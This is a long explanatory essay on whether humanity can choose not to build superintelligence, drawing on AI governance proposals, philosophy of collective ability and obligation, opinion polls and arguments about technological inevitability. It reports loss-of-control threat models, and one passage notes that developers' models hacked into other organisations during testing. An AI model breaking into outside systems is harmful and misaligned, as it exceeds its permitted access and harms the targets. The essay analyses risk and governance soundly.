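# Whether humanity can choose not to build AI that could end it

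## The argument that building dangerous AI is a choice

Several frontier developers, the companies with the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, openly aim to build machines that outdo people at almost everything. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, think such machines might kill everyone or leave most people without paid work. Some writers reply that nothing forces anyone to build them. Their case depends on how far rivals can cooperate, whether people can alter the course of technology, and how closely the end of humanity resembles the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next.

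AI developers' own warnings raise the question of whether they have to build dangerous AI. In 2023 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) quotes Amodei's estimate from that October of a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within the decade. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports both episodes from the perspective of someone sceptical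 of the threat. Within days Amodei was calling for slower work, and Altman agreed but added that "pacing" does not mean stopping.

Anthropic has an explanation for carrying on, which Lawfare quotes. The company calls its position "peculiar" but sees no contradiction in it: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that not building would cost humanity the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the warnings serve the companies' interests, though they also think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. These explanations reject different steps of a single argument:

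1. Certain AI systems carry a serious risk of ending humanity, or would strip most human labour of its value.
2. Such systems exist only if identifiable people build them.
3. Those people can together refrain from building them.
4. No benefit of building them now justifies the risk.
5. So those people should refrain.

Refraining means deliberately not building a kind of system that one could build, whether temporarily or permanently. A developer who exaggerates the danger to impress investors does not believe premise 1. A developer who says that AI is coming regardless denies premise 3, and another who points to the diseases AI will cure denies premise 4.

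### A threat that people make

The argument takes premise 1 as given. The premise covers superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people in all areas. The main fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, say they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records wide disagreement among experts about both the likelihood and the severity of loss of control. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that AI companies have any idea how to build superintelligence.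 An October 2026 review of the experiments, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but attributed this to immature testing methods and did not conclude that the risk is low. The other half of the premise concerns full automation, in which machines do practically all paid work at lower cost than people. This could happen without any loss of control.

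Premise 2 seems obvious, but familiar ways of talking about AI obscure it. In *Which AI Risks Matter?*, Campanella (2024) compares the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity to a future asteroid strike, and to the way the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by pure chance. An asteroid stays on course unless people detect it and build something to deflect it, and the ancestors of gorillas could not have chosen to prevent the human line from emerging. Superintelligence, by contrast, can emerge only if engineers work on it, investors pay them and governments allow it.

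To a nurse in Peru or the government of a small country, AI built by strangers in California is an outside threat, much as an asteroid would be. Each developer sees its rivals' AI the same way. The danger is clearly of the developers' own making only when they are considered as a group.

Premise 2 also does not guarantee that developers will know when they are building dangerous AI. Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human* that modern AI systems learn from data how to reach a goal, without step-by-step instructions, and that their developers cannot reliably predict what they will do. He also notes that AI contributes more and more to its own improvement. People still have to supply the chips and electricity, so the premise holds, but the decision that matters may come well before anyone has built a superintelligence.

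Only a few companies are building the most advanced AI, at least for now. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down, should that become necessary. The signatories that Fortune (2026) names came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Any list of leading developers would also include Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Borretti, in *On Inevitability*, points out that only America and China are in the AI race, whereas even North Korea managed to build a nuclear weapon.

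Money and hardware explain most of this. To train a leading model, a company repeatedly adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system scores well on its tasks. That takes enormous quantities of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies in the world make. Aguirre compared the people and money going into AI by early 2025 to a dozen Manhattan Projects.

### The case for "can"

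The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which people have defended publicly for only a few years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote for a circle of people who already feared extinction but had mostly ruled out trying to prevent the "doom machine". By her account, they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI and found it too hard, then dismissed stopping dangerous AI as unrealistic because it would require coordinating many people. Grace objected to this double standard, arguing that if very hard technical problems deserve enormous effort, very hard political problems might too.

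Grace gave several reasons for thinking that slowing AI down was less hopeless than it looked. Societies have held back valuable technologies before, out of concern for safety or ethics. People can also coordinate without a treaty that everyone wants to break. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, and no world government has to enforce this because people don't want to eat it. If AI is likely enough to kill the people who build it, then spreading good information might do much to dissuade them. Grace also argued that people who said "we" could not slow AI down usually meant the United States or their own circle of safety researchers, and stopped looking for options once that group had no good ones.

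The sand comparison works only if the builders themselves think the risk is high. Someone who expects near-certain death from superintelligence has no reason to race to build it, but someone who puts the danger at 10% may well accept it for the chance of a fortune and a cure for cancer. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of extinction at 5–10%, so by her own figures, information alone might not be enough to deter builders. She tentatively favored slowing AI down and firmly held that people should at least think about it.

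Her notes also contain the bluntest denial of premise 3, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and fully accepts premise 1. He wrote that people cannot just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, he argued, five others will be able to. He thought that if all the big actors held back together, they would only gain time, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the whole Earth.

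The proposals of 2025 are best read as attempts to meet that condition, or to get near it. Aguirre, a physicist, wants to close what he calls the gates to AGI and superintelligence. Governments would track the computation used to train and run AI, and cap it by law and through security features in the chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, and the most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could build them. Governments could enforce these rules through the few firms that supply the hardware. The AI researcher David Krueger goes further in *AI is not inevitable* (2025), the essay in which he launched the nonprofit Evitable. He would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and he thinks the barriers to doing so "are political, not technical".

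Both plans address Yudkowsky's argument about hardware, but neither fully addresses software. If researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, a fixed cap would allow more capable systems every year, and the authorities would have to keep lowering it. Krueger's plan leaves less room for such gains than Aguirre's, but it would require giving up more.

Nate Sharpe, an outsider to the field, wrote his essay after a twelve-week course on AI safety and discovered just before publishing it that others had made much the same case years earlier. He mainly wanted to make not building AGI an option people could discuss. He thought an immediate halt was neither feasible nor quite warranted yet, so he proposed that governments agree in advance on the warning signs that would trigger one. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied in the comments that calling a moratorium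 unrealistic helps make it so. Carl Shulman, a researcher, argued that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from building something that might overthrow them, if they believed in the risk and made it a priority. But he thought a pause by the United States alone would make the race tighter and more dangerous. On this view, premise 3 holds if the two governments act together, but either would be unwise to act on it alone.

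In the Guardian in July 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued against the belief that nobody decides which technologies get built. Altman had told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", and a Silicon Valley movement called effective accelerationism holds that no one can stop technological progress. Lovely answered that technology is the product of human choices, and that although powerful forces shape those choices, people have reshaped them before. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) comes closer to the view that Lovely attacks. It describes a rite of passage for humanity that is "both turbulent and inevitable", though it calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

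### Never, not yet, or something else

Pleas to "not build it" can mean at least three things, and the same author often slides between them.

| What people would do | What it requires | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Never build such systems | A ban that every later generation keeps, even as the hardware gets cheaper | Grace, for any systems that turn out to be intrinsically unsafe |
| Not build them yet | A test for when to go ahead, and someone with the authority to apply it | Sharpe, Krueger, Aguirre |
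| Build something else | A line between safe and dangerous systems that developers can't drift across | Aguirre, Sharpe |

Hardly any of these writers base their case on never building dangerous AI. Sharpe writes "right now, or maybe ever". Krueger says that a supporter need only think it wrong for humanity to build superintelligence now. In his closing chapter, *The choice before us*, Aguirre says that people could still go further later, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion. Even the campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants to ban superintelligence, not AI in general.

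The distinction matters because an objection to one demand often doesn't apply to the others. Perhaps no ban can last for centuries, but a ten-year delay could still be useful. Grace thought people often make the mistake of treating a halt that can't be permanent as no halt at all. She argued that even a year or two gives time for safety research, and for politics and public opinion to change.

Keeping to less dangerous kinds of AI would also be difficult. Aguirre's "Tool AI" may be autonomous, general or highly intelligent, or even two of these, but not all three to a high degree. Sharpe's examples in 2025 were AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is intelligent but narrow; self-driving cars, which are intelligent and autonomous; and chatbots, which are intelligent and general but do not plan and act for themselves. Chatbots no longer fit that description well.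 ABC11 reports that in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during testing, although people had switched off some of the safeguards. Developers added autonomy to general-purpose systems within about a year, and customers wanted it, so any rule against combining all three properties would have to hold despite such demand.

Slowing down, which Amodei and Altman favour, is not one of the three, because the companies would still build the systems later. A firm limit on capability would count as refraining once a company reached the limit and stopped.

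### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Premise 4 is a comparison, so assessing it requires an account of what people would give up. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, delay would mean more deaths. Grace acknowledges that, with a delay, people now alive could die shortly before the world becomes far better. She and Aguirre reply that narrower AI could deliver much of the medicine without the danger, but neither settles the empirical question of how much. Krueger argues that the risk is not worth taking if there is any alternative that isn't horrible. Some people reject the premise altogether because they would welcome AI successors and do not count the replacement of humanity as a loss.

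Matthew Barnett, another commenter under Sharpe's essay, used a model by the economist Chad Jones to argue that the whole dispute is about premise 4. In Barnett's version, a planner speeds up AI until the marginal gain in growth equals the marginal rise in the one-off chance of extinction. He argues that each company weighs most of what a planner would, because the people who build AI would die with everyone else in a catastrophe and everyone would share in the cures and higher incomes. Barnett concludes that if developers press on, it is because they have different estimates of the risk and the reward, not because they are caught in a trap they would all like to escape.

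That would make premise 3 easy to grant, since people who want to stop could stop. But the stakes are less evenly spread than Barnett allows. The founders of the winning company stand to gain wealth and a place in history, while a bus driver runs the same risk of death without the prospect of those rewards. People also have no right to accept a one-in-ten gamble on behalf of eight billion others, even if they would accept it for themselves.

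The argument also does not show that any one company should stop while the others continue, because premises 1 to 4 and the "should" in line 5 apply to developers as a group. Anthropic's defence of its "calculated bet" addresses the choice facing a single company. A company could accept every line of the argument, sincerely wish that all developers would stop, and still keep building.

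## What it means to say that humanity can refrain

Premise 3 holds that the people who build dangerous AI can together refrain from building it. "Can" is harder to pin down for a crowd than for one person. Someone who says that humanity can refrain from building superintelligence might mean any of these:

1. Physical possibility: nothing in the laws of nature or the present state of the world rules out a future without superintelligence.
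2. Individual ability: each person could do whatever refraining would ask of them.
3. Joint ability: people have open to them a pattern of acts that would reliably prevent superintelligence if each did a suitable part.
4. Group agency: humanity is a group agent, organised so that it can decide to refrain and carry out the decision.

People can have the joint ability to do something without forming a group agent. So those who say humanity has the joint ability to refrain and those who deny that humanity is a group agent may both be right.

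### Six strangers on a beach

Suppose a current has carried a swimmer just past where anyone can stand, and six strangers are on the beach. None swims well enough to go out alone, but if all six link arms and wade in, the one at the far end can reach the swimmer. Rescues like this are a standard example in the philosophy of groups, and Stephanie Collins uses one throughout her book *Group Duties*.

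It is physically possible for the swimmer to survive even if all six strangers are asleep, because a wave might throw him ashore. But this sense of possibility is too weak to be of much use. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) points out that he could happen to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, though he does not have the ability to do it. He counts a person as able to do something only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up.

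By that test, each stranger has the individual ability to wade in up to the chest and hold on to a neighbour. Each would have it even if there were only three of them, but a chain of three would not reach the swimmer. Joint ability also requires that the members' actions be enough together. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, says that an unorganised group is able to produce an outcome when each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour across the group, and that pattern would robustly secure the outcome. Six strangers meet this condition because a chain of six tends to reach the swimmer. The word "robustly" rules out outcomes that depend on luck. Fifty philosophers can each throw a dart at a board, but they are not able to make all fifty darts hit the bull's-eye, because somebody will nearly always miss.

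The strangers lack group agency. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, adapts her conditions for it from Philip Pettit and David Schweikard. Somebody must set shared goals and a procedure for assigning roles, somebody must assign the roles, and at least two people must consider those goals and roles in their own decisions. A lifeguard club meets these conditions, but six sunbathers do not, at least until one of them starts giving orders.

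Christian List and Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), explain why a crowd does not become an agent simply by having opinions. An agent needs beliefs and aims that hang together well enough to act on, and adding up the views of sensible people may not produce any. Suppose three people vote on whether to ban superintelligence, and on the reasons for a ban:

| | It is too dangerous to build | If it is too dangerous, governments should ban it | Governments should ban it |
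|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a ban, and a majority rejects the ban. To act as one, the three need a rule for such cases. They could vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows, which here would commit them to a ban that two of the three oppose. Parliaments and company boards have rules of this sort, but humanity does not.

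Philosophers disagree about how much people must know before they have joint ability. Felix Pinkert's conditions, as Wringe describes them in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, are strict. People are immediately able to do something together only if exactly one workable plan stands out and each believes that her own part in it is necessary. If there is also a rope, and nobody knows whether the others are thinking of the rope or the chain, the six cannot yet save the swimmer. They may still be able to do so in steps, if they can first do something they know will make a single plan stand out.

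Wringe thinks Pinkert asks too much. He imagines rescuers who save a whole drowning crew one by one. At each point they see only how to reach the next person, and merely hope that they can save the rest. Wringe argues that if rescuers in their position would usually succeed, they were able from the start to save everyone, whatever they believed. Collins objects to the demand for a single plan, because humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable in many different ways, and many of the people contributing to it are only trying to go on holiday.

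The disagreement affects premise 3, because several plans for refraining compete. Aguirre would cap computation, Krueger would get rid of the chips, and Sharpe would have governments agree on warning signs. On Pinkert's account, people are not immediately able to refrain together until one plan stands out, while on Collins's account they may already be able to. Pinkert's account at least suggests a remedy. *The possibility of collective moral obligations* (2020) argues that joint ability depends heavily on shared beliefs, so one can deliberately create it in a set of people by giving them information, as someone does by shouting "make a chain!"

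### Companies, states and eight billion people

Each of the few companies that build the leading models is a group agent, with a board that can make decisions and staff who carry them out. Each could stop training more capable systems. If all of them did, nobody else would have the chips and engineers to build superintelligence for some time. The companies therefore have joint ability until others catch up, but they do not have group agency, because they share no body with the authority to set a limit or to tell a company that it has crossed one. Amodei and Altman both spoke up for slower work in September 2026, but holding similar opinions does not give them that authority.

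It also matters how many of them have to act. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, distinguishes four cases, using a removal company whose men have dropped a piano on a child:

- Every extra pair of hands relieves the child a little, so the more the better.
- The piano takes all four men, so each of them is necessary.
- The company has eight men and any four would do.
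- Four would do, and a fifth would get in the way.

Every company has to take part in refraining from building superintelligence, since one developer that carries on can build what the others gave up. Regulation needs fewer participants. If the governments with power over the few firms that make advanced chips acted together, what other governments did would matter much less. If Shulman is right about the dangers of a pause by the United States alone, one country slowing down could do harm unless another country joined in.

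The United States and China are group agents too, though slower and more divided than a company. Each can stop its own developers, and together they could stop nearly all frontier AI development. They share no government, but they could create a group agent for this one purpose by setting up a treaty organisation that could set limits and inspect data centres. Whether each country would then comply is a question for game theory.

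If humanity as a whole refrains from building superintelligence, nearly everyone's part is to carry on as before. Collins describes two journalists, Anna and Berta, who each know something scandalous and could bring down a government if both published. If the group also includes Carol, who knows nothing, the three of them can still do it, and Carol's part is to stay out of the way. By the same reasoning, humanity can refrain from building superintelligence because a few thousand executives, engineers and officials can, and the other eight billion people are in Carol's position. Collins grants that a claim of this kind may be true and still be pointless to make. It can also mislead, because "humanity" covers both a nurse in Peru and the head of an AI company, and only the head of the company has anything to stop doing.

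Humanity's joint ability to refrain could fail because developers cannot reliably predict what a system will do before they train it, so a company that meant to stop just short of superintelligence might overshoot. Like the philosophers with their darts, each company could aim, but the outcome would not be robust. Good intentions may therefore not be enough if everyone's part is "do not build superintelligence". The pattern is far more reliable if everyone's part is "do not train anything above this size", although people would have to give up many harmless systems and keep lowering the limit as software improved.

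Hardly anyone claims that humanity is a group agent. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who would welcome AI successors, starts from the premise that no body speaks for humanity. Collins considers three ways an unorganised group might still seem to make a decision, and argues that none is really a decision by the group. Every member might independently decide to aim at the same thing, but these would still be individual decisions, with no rule about how many would be enough. Members might argue until they agree, but each still has the final say over her own choice. Or they might make conditional promises, as when one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other answers "Then I will". The philosopher David Velleman thinks two people who talk like this settle the matter together. A developer that says it would stop if its rivals did has made the first promise in such an exchange,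 but it still needs an answer from every rival that matters.

### Whether a crowd with no will of its own can have a duty

Most moral philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. A defender of AI development can use this principle to argue that humanity has no duty to refrain, however dangerous superintelligence may be. The argument is that only something that can try to refrain can have a duty to refrain, and humanity cannot try to do anything because it has no common will.

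Lawford-Smith accepts most of this. In her example, a student misses a protest because her flatmate has locked her in the bathroom. It would be no use telling the student that the laws of physics allow her to be there. The relevant sense of "can" concerns what an agent would achieve by trying, and Lawford-Smith finds it hard to say what trying would be for a group such as "university students". She therefore thinks it a mistake to assign obligations to humanity, the affluent or the global community. Saying that such a group has an obligation often fails to tell any member what to do. Collins agrees, although she thinks humanity has abilities. She argues that abilities help to explain how things come about, whereas obligations guide decisions, which humanity does not make.

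Wringe disagrees, using another rescue case. A boat is sinking close to land. The crew could bring it in if they had only the non-swimmers to carry, but they are too busy keeping it afloat to organise anybody. If the swimmers jump out and make for the shore, everyone lives. No single swimmer can save the boat by jumping, and there is no time to set up a procedure for deciding. If the swimmers stayed aboard and the others drowned, the swimmers could hardly say afterwards that they had no obligation because, as an unorganised group, they could not have saved anyone.

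This is convincing about the boat, but less so about humanity. The swimmers all want the same thing, and each can see what she has to do. Lawford-Smith accepts that people who are alert to one another can act together reliably in such conditions, but she points out that climate change is different, because people acting on their own initiative would not find the roles that a sensible plan would give them. Most people would have the same problem in refraining from superintelligence, though perhaps not the heads of AI companies, who know well what stopping would involve. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher argues that people in unstructured groups can hold duties jointly. According to Wringe, even she denies that humanity as a whole has such duties, because its members cannot coordinate in the right way.

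There may also be wrongs that no agent commits. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, describes two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die without surgery. Slice would have to cut and Patch would have to stitch, and a cut without stitches would make the death agonising. Each will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Yet the patient seems wronged. Estlund proposes a "plural requirement" with three parts: if Slice cuts, Patch is obliged to stitch; if Patch will stitch, Slice is obliged to cut; and it ought to be the case that both do their parts. The requirement applies to the pair of acts, and neither doctor is individually obliged to meet it. If it would be wrong for each AI developer to stop alone, as Anthropic's defence implies, then the public could be wronged in the same way as the patient,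 without any one developer acting wrongly.

Virginia Held offered a more practical answer in a 1970 article that asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In her main example, which Lawford-Smith quotes, seven strangers are sitting in a subway car when the second smallest gets up, knocks the smallest to the floor and strangles him. The other five do nothing for five minutes, by which time the victim is dead. None of them could have stopped the attacker alone, but any two very probably could have, without serious injury. Held judged the five responsible together because any reasonable person would have wanted to stop the attack and it was obvious what that required. Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, concludes from this that strangers can be blamed when they have the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together,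 whether or not they are organised.

Held added that even random strangers may be to blame for failing to form a group that could act. On this view each person has a duty to organise, and the lack of a common will does not excuse them, because creating one is part of that duty. Lawford-Smith denies that unorganised groups have duties, but she too proposes that individuals should become more responsive to one another or build groups that can act. So even if "ought implies can" excuses humanity as a whole, it does not excuse every person from trying to organise.

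Lawford-Smith points out that a duty to organise raises its own difficulty, because nobody can organise alone. If a person is obliged to join in only when she reasonably believes that others will, she may first have to get them to join, and before that make herself able to do so, with no obvious end. On the beach this problem is solved almost at once, because anyone can shout. With AI it takes longer, but there are still real steps that one person or a small group can take. The employees of rival companies who petitioned the US government in July 2026 were trying to create an ability to act together that they did not yet have.

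It matters how much people risk by taking such steps. Lawford-Smith argues that the German army was probably unable to overthrow Hitler, even though it had weapons and was close to him, because any soldier who started planning a coup would soon have confided in an informer and been killed. Wringe replies that the soldiers might still have stopped him if each had tried in the right way, and that if so, there is a sense in which they could have done it. He adds that even if they had no obligation to try, the reason could be the danger of betrayal and the effects of fear rather than inability. An engineer who proposes to colleagues that they stop building more capable models risks a job and some valuable shares, which is a much weaker excuse on either account.

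### Can't, won't, and can't bring themselves to

People often say that humanity cannot refrain when they mean that it will not. Estlund illustrates the difference with the example of dancing like a chicken during a lecture, which he could easily do but never will. Yudkowsky argues that other groups will soon be able to do whatever one group can. This is a strong reason to expect that somebody will build AGI, but it does not show that any of those groups is unable to refrain.

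Estlund uses another example to answer the objection that ambition and fear of rivals are too deep in human nature for people to stop. Bill dumps his rubbish by the side of the road. He has no phobia or compulsion, but he is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to take it to the dump. Nobody would conclude that Bill is free to go on dumping. Now suppose that Nina has the same excuse, then Kim, and so on until it covers the whole human race. Each person's excuse is as weak as Bill's, however many people share it. Estlund accepts that a society can do something only if its members can do the acts it requires, but he denies that people are unable to do something merely because they cannot bring themselves to do it.

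He does allow for excuses. Suppose that someone could save lives only by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon, but is too afraid of heights to step onto it. That person is still required to cross, but the fear may excuse the failure. It excuses much less if the same person would cross to save a cat. A company that could not bring itself to delay a model for safety, but regularly delayed models for commercial reasons, would have a similarly weak excuse.

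*Feasibility* rejects a test based on what would happen if people tried. It proposes a more constrained one, and concludes that some demands on groups that look feasible are not. Even on Estlund's view, unwillingness matters a great deal when choosing a policy. He borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to agree to review a book and then write the review, but who will never write it if he agrees. Arguably the professor should decline so that somebody else can do it. Similarly, states may have a duty to sign and keep a treaty against superintelligence, and yet do better not to sign one that some of them will secretly break. People's unwillingness to refrain doesn't excuse what they do, but it is a good reason not to rely on a plan that requires them to refrain.

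### Whether the will exists

Opinion polls are the usual evidence that people want to refrain. In January 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded. Sixty per cent favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% would make developers prove their systems were safe before releasing them. That spring Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

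In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead. It leaves open whether people should ever build it. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

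The institute also polled 2,000 American adults shortly before it released the statement. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would be content with a good safety test, and a developer might claim to agree with the second group already.

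Campaigners for restrictions commissioned both the British poll and the institute's. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in technology and had no obvious reason to seek support for going slower. It is fair to conclude that most people in these two countries would rather developers took more care. But respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and the figures don't show how many would hold to their answer if it meant waiting longer for a cure, or if they believed that China was carrying on. They also don't cover public opinion in China, whose government would have to be part of any lasting halt.

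A majority opinion is also not a decision. As the votes of Ana, Ben and Chen show, a public can believe that superintelligence is too dangerous, believe that governments should ban what is too dangerous, and still oppose a ban. Even if a public consistently wanted a ban, most of its members would be in Carol's position, with no model to stop training. They can vote, join campaigns and press their governments to act. But if every developer has to stop, no amount of public support is enough while one continues.

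What people want also depends on what they expect to happen. This worries Wringe, who rejects the idea that a group loses its obligation once its members stop believing that anything will work, because anyone could then lighten their own duties by spreading pessimism. Experiments suggest that believing an outcome is inevitable can change people's preferences as well as their hopes. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that lower speed limits were definitely coming and others that they might still not come. Participants who thought the change was certain viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who thought it might still fail viewed it less favourably.

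Laurin later looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she found that San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before, and that Americans viewed Trump's presidency more favorably just after his inauguration than just before. People had long known that both were coming, so certainty alone had not fully reconciled them to either. None of these studies was about AI. If the pattern carries over, people told that superintelligence is certain to arrive would become more willing to accept it, while people told that it is likely but that they could still stop it would become more opposed to it.

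## Whether the course of technology is fixed

If superintelligence is coming whatever people do, premise 3 is false and all anyone can do is prepare. That is the inevitability thesis in its strict sense: somebody will build a technology whatever anyone now decides. But people who call a technology inevitable often mean something weaker, and four different claims go by the name:

- Eventually: somebody will build it at some point in the future.
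- Soon: somebody will build it within a stated time, such as ten years.
- In this form: somebody will build the kind of system now under development, and no safer design will take its place.
- Whatever we do: nothing that people could now decide would prevent it.

Someone may expect superintelligence soon simply because they think nobody will try to stop it. The claim that it will arrive eventually is a problem only for people who want it never to be built, and the claim about its form is a problem for those who, like Aguirre, want to build something else. Only the claim that it will arrive whatever we do directly contradicts premise 3.

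### The stream and the valley

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells automation and hopes to automate the whole economy, published an essay arguing that the course of technology is fixed. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers may slow but not stop, rather than to a ship's captain who can choose where to go. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, regardless of what people choose now.

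Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before somebody had learned to grind lenses. They call these dependencies the tech tree, and they think people discover it rather than design it.

As evidence, the essay cites inventors who arrived at the same technology at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Bell's filing was the fifth of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth. The essay also gives an example from AI. It estimates that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around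 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Societies without contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

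They then argue that governments can hold back a technology that has a good substitute, as nuclear power does, or one that would take decades to pay off, as human cloning would. Bans fail, they say, when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and they cite nuclear weapons and strong encryption. AI that replaces workers altogether would offer such an advantage, because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that went without it would soon fall far behind. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hurry full automation along or wait for others to do it. The three founders would hurry it, because they expect medical cures and great abundance, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to join them.

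A commercial interest is a good reason to check an argument but doesn't refute it. A bigger limitation is the essay's narrow claim. It denies only that humanity can give up a transformative technology altogether, and accepts that delay and regulation may be possible. Someone who wants to wait thirty years could accept nearly all of it. The essay also doesn't discuss extinction, so it doesn't address whether an AI that might kill its owners still counts as an overwhelming advantage.

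The comparison to water in a valley is also in some tension with Barnett's comment under Sharpe's essay. Barnett implied that developers could stop if they changed their minds about the risk, and the comparison leaves no room for that choice.

### Two inventors with one idea

Kevin Kelly (2010) had already drawn a similar conclusion from simultaneous invention. He reasoned that if separate inventors keep arriving at equivalent machines, rerunning history from the start would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

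*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* mentions 150 such coincidences that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented in 1922, and 261 that the sociologist Robert Merton found in 1961. Merton even called discoveries made only once the exceptions that need explaining. But these lists don't show how often multiple invention happens. The same article reports tentative estimates by the economist Matt Clancy that the frequency of simultaneous discovery in science is around 2–3%, and that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within the next decade.

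These low figures are weaker evidence against the thesis than they seem. Once Bell's telephone was on sale, nobody had much reason to invent it again, so many inventions that were made only once might have been made by someone else if the first inventor had not succeeded. Clancy also notes that the range of possible technologies can be vast while the useful ones are few, and that inventors can probably discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. It is reasonable to think that someone else would have made most important inventions, though perhaps much later.

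That makes individual inventors replaceable, but it doesn't mean inventors as a group had no choice. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, Héroult would still have made it cheaply. Nobody knows what would have happened if everyone with the necessary skill had wanted to leave aluminium alone, because none of them had any reason to. The fact that two men independently pursued the same invention suggests that it was attractive, but doesn't show that they were unable to choose otherwise.

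AI developers are also much less independent than Hall and Héroult were. Borretti describes researchers moving constantly between the same few companies, which adopt the same methods at about the same time. We would expect companies that hire each other's staff to make similar progress, so their similarity is weak evidence that AI would arise anywhere. It does suggest that one company could easily take up work another had abandoned.

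Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology has a logic of its own and shapes society more than people shape it. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that key ideas about neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them very useful. If nobody had thought of these ideas before computing became cheap, any doctoral student could then have experimented until someone did. On this account, a breakthrough in AI comes within a limited period that begins when computing becomes cheap enough.

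This is a good argument against trying to stop AI by keeping one idea secret. It also supports Aguirre and Krueger's hardware plans, because if AI becomes possible when computation gets cheap, limits on chips can postpone it.

### Societies that went without

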